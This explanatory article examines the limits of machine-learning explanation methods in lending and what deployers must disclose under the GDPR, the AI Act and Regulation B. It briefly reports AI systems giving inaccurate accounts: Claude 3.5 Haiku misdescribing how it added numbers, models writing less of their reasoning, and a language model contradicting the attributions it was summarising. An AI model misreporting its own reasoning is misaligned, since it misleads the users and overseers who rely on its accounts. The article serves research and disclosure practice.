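# Disclosing the limitations of explanation methods to stakeholders in deployed machine learning

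## What explanation methods are and what there is to disclose about them

An explanation method is a procedure that produces a statement about why a machine learning model gave a particular output. The statement might rank the inputs that mattered or describe what would have changed the result. Banks use these methods to give reasons for refusing a loan, insurers use them to account for a premium, and engineers use them to find out why a model went wrong. Explanation methods make errors separate from those of the models they describe. An organisation that passes an explanation on to a customer, a loan officer or a regulator therefore has limitations of both the model and the method to disclose, as well as a further set that no method can remove.

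### Why some models need a separate explanation

People can read some models directly. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) sets out the strictest standard for this, which is that a person could work through the model unaided and arrive at its output. A short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few familiar inputs meets this standard, but large collections of trees and multi-layer neural networks do not.

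Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from four sets of decision trees, 1,650 trees in all, and a neural network. Each of these five parts estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and a second, smaller network combines the estimates. Anyone with the files can print every number in the model and still not know why it rated one applicant a bad risk. Lenders accept this opacity because readable models often perform worse. On 6,517 test applications, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) wrongly flagged 570 people who had repaid their loans, while the combined model wrongly flagged 40.

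Some researchers hope to read neural networks by working out what their internal parts compute, but they disagree about how far this will get. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team gave up its more ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025. Anthropic's team has since moved away from its long-term aim of a full account and towards nearer-term safety work, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Cammarata, however, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, knowing what a neuron responds to does not by itself give a bank a reason it could put in a letter.

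The usual remedy for a model that people cannot read is a post-hoc explanation, computed after the fact. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find it ironic that the answer to one complicated algorithm is to add another. Because a separate procedure produces the explanation, usually by approximation, the explanation can differ from how the model actually reached its decision.

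### A lender simple enough to check

An invented lender will serve as the running example. Its whole model is one line:

score = 500 + income − 2 × debt

Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 520 or more. One applicant has an income of 30 and debt of 12. Their score is 500 + 30 − 24 = 506, so the lender refuses the loan.

A model like this needs no explanation method, but it is a useful example because a reader can check any explanation of the refusal against the formula. Nobody can do that with 1,650 trees and two neural networks, so the example makes checking look far easier than it is.

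### The forms an explanation takes

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. The refused applicant might be told: "Your income added 30 points to your score and your debt took away 24." Those numbers are relative to someone with no income and no debt. The cases a method compares against are its reference data, and choosing different ones would give different numbers. The two best-known families are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complex one near a single case.

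Attributions are the most widely used explanation methods in practice. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about thirty people at some twenty organisations and found that attributions were by far the most common technique. A 2024 survey of UK financial firms had a similar result, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors.

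A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output: "With debt of 5 instead of 12, you would have got the loan." This statement is true, because the formula then gives 500 + 30 − 10 = 520. An income of 44 would also have been enough, so there can be more than one true counterfactual.

Language models can also explain their own answers in writing. The explanation may be a *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning the model writes before its answer, or a reply to a later question about how it got there. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary addition with a sort of lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked how it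 had reached the answer, its reply described carrying digits and left out the lookup.

Such text is another output of the same opaque system, so coming from the model itself does not make it a reliable account of how the model works. It may also record less of the model's reasoning as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

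These examples are all *local* explanations, which means each concerns one output. A *global* explanation describes the whole model. "Each thousand of debt counts twice as much as each thousand of income" is a global explanation of the invented lender that omits only the starting 500 and the cut-off. The distinction matters more for an opaque model, because true local explanations may not combine into a true global one.

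### Three limitations that people confuse

Suppose a lender's scoring model gives the wrong answer for 8 in every 100 applicants. That error rate is a limitation of the model, whether or not anyone explains its scores.

Suppose the refusal letter states that a low income lowered the applicant's score. Measured from zero, income added 30 points, so the statement is false. This is a limitation of the explanation, and it is unrelated to the model's 8% error rate. A model's accuracy does not determine whether the explanations of its decisions are true. Printing "92% accurate" next to a list of reasons may lead readers to think the figure applies to the reasons.

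Finally, suppose the letter is accurate in reporting plus 30 for income and minus 24 for debt. The applicant still cannot tell whether debt should have a weight of two, whether debt of 12 makes anyone less likely to repay, or whether the rule disadvantages some groups more than others. A better explanation method would not help, because the letter is already accurate and any explanation would have the same limitation.

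Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, give the argument in general form. Researchers test whether a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with outcomes in the world, and whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison covers how the world produces those outcomes, so even perfect results on both would not show that the model works the same way. A model can predict very well from something that only correlates with the cause. Oh and Jin are writing about scientific discovery, but their argument also applies to lending. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", two questions that an applicant might easily confuse.

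In the credit model that Pratama and Tseng built, a past default on the applicant's record ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs. This is probably because another input, the loan grade, already reflects credit history and had absorbed the default's influence. A letter based on the attributions would leave the past default out. They write that such a letter "may be accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

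Explanations can fail to reveal discrimination in two ways. First, an explanation can be accurate without showing whether the model is fair. If a lender's formula uses debt, and applicants from one ethnic group carry more of it, the lender can truthfully give "debt" as the reason for every refusal, whether or not the formula is fair. Second, the attribution can be wrong. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), attribution methods divide credit between a protected characteristic and the inputs that correlate with it based on the correlations, regardless of the actual causes, and so can hide a model's use of the characteristic. An audit that relies on such methods may find unfairness but cannot rule it out.

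### Faithfulness and stability

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) tie it to the model's behaviour for a particular input, which is the sense that matters to someone whose application was refused.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or when someone reruns the method on the same input. Reruns can differ because many methods rely on random samples. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. With many samples, SHAP gave practically identical numbers across runs on two of the datasets. LIME's ranking of input features was generally less reliable.

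Calling an explanation "stable" requires specifying whether the ranking of the inputs or the size of their attributions is stable. In experiments in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping numerical inputs into bands shifted the size of SHAP attributions by up to 59 times the method's own random variation but hardly changed the ranking of the inputs. A lender could call those explanations stable if it prints only its top three reasons, but not if it prints the points attributed to each input.

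Stability is also not evidence of faithfulness. If a lender's formula does not use employment history, refusal letters that all give "short employment history" as the reason would be perfectly stable but false.

Complete faithfulness is out of reach for many systems, and Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, have proved it. Leaving out small terms, their result is:

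prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task

Prediction error here is the expected logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Complexity is the average length of the shortest program that would produce the output from the input. If the task is complex and the model performs well, the explanation has to be long, and beyond some length no person can understand it. However, an explanation is "completely faithful" under the theorem only if it allows someone to reconstruct the model's entire behaviour to any precision. An accurate statement of the main reason for one refusal does not have to meet such a demanding standard. The theorem is therefore a good reason to stop promising complete explanations, but it does not excuse giving wrong ones.

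### The Financial Stability Institute's list

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation methods that financial supervisors should understand. The list suits other fields equally well. The right-hand column shows how each limitation applies to the invented lender.

| Limitation | Meaning | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not match what the model did | The letter gives short employment history as the reason, and the formula has no such input |
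| Instability | A small change in the input produces a very different explanation | Debt rises from 12 to 12.1, the score slips from 506 to 505.8, and the main reason switches from debt to income |
| Failure to generalise | An explanation does not hold for a wider population | Staff conclude that debt is behind all refusals, but someone with an income of 10 and no debt scores 510 and also gets a refusal |
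| No ground truth | No generally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | Hardly arises, because anyone can check a claim against the formula |
| Misleading plausibility | A misleading explanation can look convincing | The letter gives the applicant's youth as the reason, which sounds sensible, and age is not in the formula |

The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, and it omits a case that matters for disclosure, in which the explanation is true but the decision it explains is unfair or groundless. All five entries concern whether an explanation is right about the model, or how anyone would know. An organisation that copied the five into its documents would therefore leave this case out.

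Explanations have "no ground truth" in the sense that researchers have no agreed test of whether a short statement accurately represents what a model computed. There is still a fact about what the model computed, even when it runs to millions of steps. One common test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. The two can disagree. For example, suppose a lender refuses anyone with either of two warning marks on file, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names one mark does well on the first test, because that mark alone is enough for a refusal, but does badly on the second, because the other mark still leads to a refusal.

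Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third in common use, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is a real requirement with some details left open, and that whoever runs the test has to justify how they fill in those details for their particular use. That seems right, and it means that "we tested our explanations for faithfulness" tells stakeholders almost nothing unless the organisation names the test.

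Plausibility is probably the hardest of the five for a reader to guard against. Pratama and Tseng gave SHAP and LIME results to a small language model and had it write the reasons in prose, a design other researchers have recommended. In the case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. The language model wrote a fluent explanation that listed age, income and the venture as raising the risk, although the attributions had all three lowering it. It also left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. Pratama and Tseng suspect that common assumptions about borrowers, such as that young people are risky and ventures are speculative, overrode the attributions. A loan officer who shares those assumptions would have little reason to object. Running the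 system again would not have exposed the error either, because its settings made it produce the same paragraph every time. One case cannot establish a failure rate, and much larger language models are now available.

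## Who needs an explanation and what each audience must be told

An engineer who doubts an explanation can rerun the method, change its settings or look at the training data. A loan officer usually sees only the finished explanation, and the applicant sees only a letter. A limitation that is a nuisance to the engineer can lose the applicant a loan. A workable rule is to tell people about a limitation if knowing it could change what they do next. Applying the rule requires first finding out who reads explanations and why.

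### Most explanations have stayed with engineers

The best-known evidence is a 2020 study by Bhatt and colleagues, based on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Fiddler Labs, which sells explainability software, led about twenty of the interviews, with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other thirty or so interviewees came from about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups. Around half of this group were scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who advised industry.

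Of the eight deployments the study summarises, six used feature attributions, one used counterfactual explanations, and one searched for the smallest change to an image that would cause the model to make an error. The explanations went to engineers in five deployments and to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in one each, but never to the people the model affected.

Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often disagreed with human experts, whose judgement most organisations treated as correct. Some methods were too slow to use while a customer waited, and some explanations risked exposing private training data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long, and when it did finish, it repeatedly identified unusual drivers who influenced everyone's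 premium. Many organisations had also never decided what they wanted explanations to achieve.

The study's main finding is that few explanations reach "end users", a term it does not seem to use consistently. Bhatt and colleagues define an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision with it, which would include a loan officer. But in their main credit example, decision-makers see the explanations and "end users" do not, so the term must mean the bank's customers there. The finding is therefore best supported for people affected by the model's decisions.

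These interviews are old, and the members of an organisation devoted to responsible AI were probably keener on explanation than most companies. More recent studies have similar findings, but each is narrow. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations. None reported that their organisation used explanation algorithms, although one thought their engineers "probably use everything". Three organisations had internal dashboards that showed editors what the recommendation system was doing. An engineer at another recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the system in its first year. But readers have little reason to ask why they saw a dull article, so this is weak evidence about people who have lost a loan or a benefit.

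Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods, most of them academics, and asked who the explanations in a recent project were for. Respondents could choose more than one audience: 62% chose machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% chose experts in other fields and 29% chose non-experts. The order matches the 2020 interviews, though the gap is smaller. That may be only because the survey asked about intended readers, and explanations intended for the public do not always reach them. Engineers are probably still the most common audience and affected people the least common, but no study this recent covers enough industries to settle the question.

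### Teaching people the limits

The Partnership on AI followed the interviews with a one-day workshop in February 2020, which Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) describe in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*. The 33 participants included 15 people who developed machine learning systems, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. One conclusion was that organisations have to teach stakeholders the limits of post-hoc explanations, because these can mislead by accident and people can also manipulate them to deceive. One participant said, "we do not know if we can trust that the explanation reflects reality". Another thought that data scientists were "clueless" about how to use the methods, so they need teaching too.

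*Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), Partnership on AI's summary of a workshop, describes what each group should learn about explanations. System builders should learn what explanation methods can really do for transparency, and people who use the explanations should learn their limits and how they can mislead. People affected by the decisions should learn when and how those decisions are made and how they can intervene.

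Leaving affected people out of teaching about the limits of explanations seems a mistake. A loan applicant deciding whether to use savings to pay off debt relies on the explanation at least as much as the loan officer does. The workshop collected opinions and experience but did not test any teaching, so it is better evidence that the need exists than that teaching would meet it.

### What each audience decides

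The table applies the rule about decisions to five audiences. The law sets its own minimum for some of them.

| Audience | Decision the explanation feeds | Limitation that could change the decision | Harm if nobody mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and validators | Whether to release, repair or withdraw the model | An explanation can look sensible without being faithful | They release a faulty model or repair a part that worked |
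| Executives | Whether to buy or deploy the model, and what to promise about it | An accurate explanation does not show that a decision was fair or well founded | The organisation makes promises that its explanations cannot support |
| People who act on the output, such as loan officers, clinicians and moderators | Whether to follow the model or override it | A convincing explanation is not evidence that the output is right | They wave through the model's mistakes or overrule it when it is right |
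| Affected persons | Whether to accept the decision, dispute it, or change something and try again | The reasons may leave out inputs that mattered, and a suggested change may stop working | They miss an error in their file or pay for a change that does not help |
| Auditors and regulators | Whether to accept the explanation as evidence that the organisation follows the rules | Attributions can hide the use of a protected characteristic, and the organisation chose which method to show | A discriminatory model passes inspection |

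**Engineers and validators.** Validators check a model before release. One company in the 2020 interviews explains credit models for banks, whose risk analysts review SHAP-style attributions before each launch to make sure that the model uses the inputs a person would use. The company had also tried LIME and found that its explanations did not fit human intuition. Such a review can catch a model that relies on something absurd, but it cannot distinguish a sensible model from a strange one whose explanation looks sensible, and picking the method that best matches intuition makes the strange model harder to spot. Engineers need this warning too. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents had not known how to check the quality of their explanations, and almost a quarter had not evaluated whether the explanations were correct.

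**Executives.** Executives seldom read individual explanations, so small changes in an attribution between runs hardly matter to them, but they are answerable for the system. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 72% of firms that used or planned to use AI said they made executive leadership accountable for it. Some of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed said that "higher-ups" had pushed for explainability and that it sometimes ended up as a checkbox. Clients of another organisation wanted a single explainability score for each model. Such a score would be convenient for a board paper, but it would not show whether the explanations are good enough to put in a refusal letter.

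**People who act on the output.** A workshop participant from healthcare said that clinicians need to know how a diagnostic model fails before they feel comfortable vetoing it, but sometimes have no time for the training. Content moderators face a smaller version of this problem. The credit company also highlights the word that contributed most to a review being flagged as malicious. If the highlight is wrong, a moderator may remove the review because of a word the model barely used.

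Telling people about a limitation is useful only if they can act on it. Another participant gave the example of government officials who check whether farmers comply with the rules, and warned that they grow sceptical of a model they cannot override. Telling these officials that explanations are unreliable does not help, so the organisation has to tell whoever can override the model, or give the officials that power.

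**Affected persons.** Suppose the invented lender truthfully tells its applicant that they would have got the loan with a debt of 5,000 instead of 12,000. The applicant pays off 7,000. Meanwhile, the lender raises its cut-off from 520 to 530, so the applicant reapplies with a score of 520 and is refused again. If the lender had added a sentence about how long the advice would hold, the applicant could have kept the money, or at least decided whether to take the risk.

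Workshop participants discussed a medical case that is worse because the advice appears to work. A model rates a patient as high risk, and the explanation attributes this largely to weight. The patient loses weight and the predicted risk falls. But much of the real danger came from high blood pressure, which the model does not use as an input. The patient's blood pressure has not changed, so the patient is still ill even though the explanation described the model correctly.

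Omitting reasons can do harm too. A letter based on the attributions for Pratama and Tseng's credit model would leave out a past default, so someone whose file wrongly recorded one would have no prompt to check. Participants also expected that brokers and experienced rental applicants would work out how to use the reasons next time, while people who were already disadvantaged would keep getting rejected.

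**Auditors and regulators.** More than half of the AI-using firms in the 2024 UK survey used three or more explanation methods. There are good reasons to use several, but a firm that does can send its regulator only the most reassuring set of attributions. An auditor therefore needs to know which methods the firm ran, where their results disagreed, and what the chosen one showed.

### Job titles and what people know

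Sorting people by role, as the table does, is common but crude. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that a category like "model consumer" covers both a doctor and a patient, who need quite different explanations. Roles also tend to combine what people know with what they want. Engineers are assumed to want to debug a model, for example, but a patient or a member of the public may be the first to notice an error.

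The other common approach ranks people from novice to expert. Suresh and colleagues object that a single scale leaves out what people learn from experience. An applicant who has lived on irregular income for ten years may know nothing about machine learning and still see immediately why a model has misread their bank statements.

Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (knowing how to use the tools) or personal (experience and values). Each kind can concern machine learning, the field that the data come from, or the wider social setting, which gives nine combinations. Needs come in three levels: two long-term goals (understanding and trust), seven objectives, such as justifying an action or contesting a decision, and five tasks that serve the objectives. Any need can go with any kind of knowledge. For instance, lawyers, judges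 and activists may want to contest a decision, as may the person refused.

Two loan officers at the hypothetical lender have the same title but different expertise. One has assessed borrowers for twenty years and would notice a reason that makes no financial sense. The other used to be a data analyst and would ask which reference data the attribution used. Both need the same warning, but each will need a different part of it explained.

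Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers with the framework and found that it could consistently describe the people in them. This supports using it as a vocabulary but does not show that explanations designed with it work better. The framework also has two gaps for disclosure. First, its five tasks cover how reliable a prediction is, whether the model behaves badly, what information it uses, how much each factor matters, and where the model is strong or weak, but not whether the explanation itself is right. Second, it does not settle who is owed what. A refused applicant has a claim to an honest account regardless of their knowledge, and a lender cannot interview every applicant to assess that knowledge.

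An organisation is therefore better off using people's roles to identify whom it must tell and which decision is at stake, and their knowledge and needs to judge how much it has to explain.

### When the deployer does not have the facts

All of this assumes that the organisation knows the limitations of its explanations, which is harder when, as often happens, it has bought the model from someone else. In the 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of 118 respondents, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, and 34% said they had a complete understanding. The main reason for partial understanding was the use of third-party models, which firms understood less well than their own. Third parties supplied a third of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. Yet 81% of firms already using AI used some explanation method, so many must have been explaining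 systems that they did not fully understand.

Firms appear more dependent on third-party AI in the 2026 survey, where it accounts for 53% of the systems that matter most to them, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. A Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. These figures are self-reported by about 100 firms. The 24% is not directly comparable with the 34% from 2024, which covered AI that firms had built as well as AI they had bought.

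Suppose the invented lender buys its scores from a provider, which sends back "506, main reason: debt". The provider has compared the applicant with someone who has no income and no debt, so only debt counts against the applicant. The provider then switches its reference data to a typical approved customer, with an income of 60 and debt of 10. Compared with that customer, the applicant loses 30 points for income and only 4 for debt, so the message becomes "506, main reason: income". The model, the applicant and the score have not changed, but the lender's letters now give a different reason, and nobody at the lender can explain why.

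Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies that connect an outside AI service to their own systems often log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped a particular result. Providers also update or replace the models they host. When someone disputes a decision months later, the deployer may be unable to establish which version made it, let alone whether the explanation was faithful to that version.

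Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that industry participants at Bank of England roundtables called the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings untenable for complex AI. They also complained that third-party providers still did not understand regulated firms' compliance requirements, which slowed negotiations.

A deployer may not know a model's inner workings, but it can still disclose a good deal about the limitations of its explanations. To do so, it needs to know which explanation method the provider uses, with what settings and reference data, which tests the provider ran and on which version of the model, and when any of this changes. A provider can put those facts in a contract without giving away the model. The deployer also has to give the provider information. For example, a provider that does not know a lender's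 cut-off cannot work out what would have got an applicant the loan.

If the provider refuses to share its test results or details of its model, the deployer may still learn something by submitting altered cases and watching the score. For example, if a counterfactual explanation says an application would pass with a debt of 5, the deployer can submit it with that debt and see whether it passes. This method cannot recover the provider's test results or earlier versions of the model. Where those facts are missing, the deployer should disclose that it does not know how reliable its explanations are, and an executive should hear this before signing the contract.

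## What the law and financial supervisors require

Most rules on explanations require an organisation to explain a decision or to describe a model's limitations. Hardly any cover the limitations of the explanation itself. But some rules require explanations to be accurate, and an organisation that has never tested its explanation method cannot know whether it complies with those rules.

### The right to information under the GDPR

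The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can ask the organisation responsible for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This phrase could mean anything from a sentence about credit history to the source code. The EU Court of Justice resolved much of the ambiguity on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

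The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found that the customer could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency objected that the logic was a trade secret. A federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the Vienna authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already told the customer enough. The customer appealed, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice what an explanation has to contain.

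The Court held that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, concisely and in a form the customer can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the invented lender's "with debt of 5 instead of 12, you would have got the loan" would be a good start.

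The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, because an unfaithful explanation describes a procedure that the agency did not apply. The Court did not require the agency to tell the customer how reliable its explanation was, but an agency cannot show that it complies with the ruling without evidence that its explanations are faithful.

The Court ruled that an organisation claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A provider that will not tell its customers how it produces explanations may therefore still have to tell the authority.

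A company that sells credit scores may owe applicants an explanation directly, even though the lender sends the letter. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer gives the score only a little weight, Article 15(1)(h) may not apply.

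The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider package. EU legislators were still negotiating those changes after the AI part of the package had passed, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. The current wording of *Article 86*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act (AI Act Service Desk), entitles an affected person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on output from a system in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. The decision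 must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. A loan applicant refused by a fully automated system would therefore rely mainly on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer made the decision after looking at a score.

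The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act was not postponed along with the main rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. But the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and keeps the general start date, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* still gives as 2 August 2026.

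Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet is less certain, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains the rules for classifying them. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, say that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the later timetable, to December 2027. But Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so a court might not need the classification rules to apply it.

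The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the Chapter III rules start, the Act will apply to operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts a lender from Article 86 for any scoring system it started using before 2 December 2027, until someone redesigns the system. That includes every credit-scoring system in use today, so on this reading no refused applicant can yet use the right, although it has existed since August. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody redesigns them.

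The preamble to the European Union's Omnibus gives some support to a narrower reading. It presents the grace period mainly as extra time for providers and discusses certification and product design, which have little to do with answering an applicant's letter. But the article that sets the grace period has no exception for Article 86, so a court will probably have to settle the question. Until then, deployers would be wise to prepare for requests, and applicants would be wise to cite the GDPR as well wherever it might apply. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs has already commissioned a manual for businesses on responding to Article 86 requests.

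Article 86 does not address how the deployer produces its explanation or how reliable that explanation is. One could argue that it should, given the purpose of the right. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who does not know that the stated reasons may omit an important input is badly placed to do that. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a broad reading of "meaningful", and a deployer could respond that it has explained the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as the article requires.

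The output of an explanation method may not meet even those two requirements. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which applies Article 86 to credit scoring, argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for the task and that "explanation" needs to be interpreted broadly. The invented lender shows why this is plausible. A list of points for income and debt omits the cut-off of 520, which is one main element of the lender's decision. The list also does not show whether a loan officer could have overridden the score.

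### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. A lender that refuses an application must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons, even if it used a complex model to decide. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

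The official commentary on Regulation B is more specific than the AI Act about the content of reasons. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. A lender that sent out the language model's account from Pratama and Tseng's audit would have broken this rule, however sensible the account sounded. A lender also cannot leave out a principal reason just because the applicant would find it baffling, and the commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter that gives only "debt" as a reason can comply. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

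Under the commentary, lenders can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed, or they can use another method that gives similar results. The two groups are different reference data, so the principal reason can depend on which one the lender picks. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell the applicant which group it used.

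In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, published two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. The first said that a lender cannot use a model so complicated that the lender is unable to give specific reasons. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The footnote did not require lenders to tell applicants about the limits of explanations, but it connected the legal duty to the quality of the explanation method, which few official documents do.

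The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Circulars interpret a regulation and cannot create or remove a duty, so lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons. But they no longer have an official statement of what accuracy means for an explanation method. A lender that stopped validating its explanations because the footnote was withdrawn would take a considerable risk.

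The 2026 changes to Regulation B grew out of a proposal that the bureau published in November 2025. The proposal covered lenders that discourage people from applying, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, which is the unequal effect of a rule that looks neutral. It proposed no changes to section 1002.9, which covers reasons for refusal, but it could still matter to refused applicants because it would end disparate impact claims under Regulation B. Such a claim is the obvious way to challenge a reason that is truthful but works against one ethnic group.

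Colorado's SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also creates duties to affected people. A national lender should check its refusal letters against that law separately, because complying with Regulation B may not be enough.

### What a provider must tell a deployer

Article 13 of the AI Act entitles a deployer that has bought its model to some of the facts it needs from the provider. According to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to understand their outputs and use them appropriately, and must come with clear instructions. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, adds that the instructions should cover the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance".

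Those limitations concern the system, but two points in Article 13(3)(b) concern its explanations more directly. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, and they must give deployers the information they need to interpret that output. The engineering guide in aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies both as requirements that explanation techniques directly help meet. If a system has a built-in explanation feature, a description of what the feature can do is arguably incomplete unless it also covers where the feature fails. The article does not state this outright, and a provider could read it more narrowly.

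Suppose the invented lender buys its scores from a provider that returns "506, main reason: debt". Article 13 would give the lender a good basis for asking how the provider arrives at the main reason and what reference data it uses. If the provider returns only "506" and the lender runs LIME on the model to produce its own reasons, Article 13 does not cover LIME's limitations. The provider has no explanation feature to describe, and the article does not require the lender to write instructions for its own loan officers.

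*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes closing part of this gap with explanation cards, which are documents that accompany an explanation and include its limitations. A provider could supply the card to meet its duties under Article 13, and the deployer could use it to prepare the explanation it owes an affected person under Article 86. Neither article requires a card, so for now a deployer that wants one has to negotiate for it.

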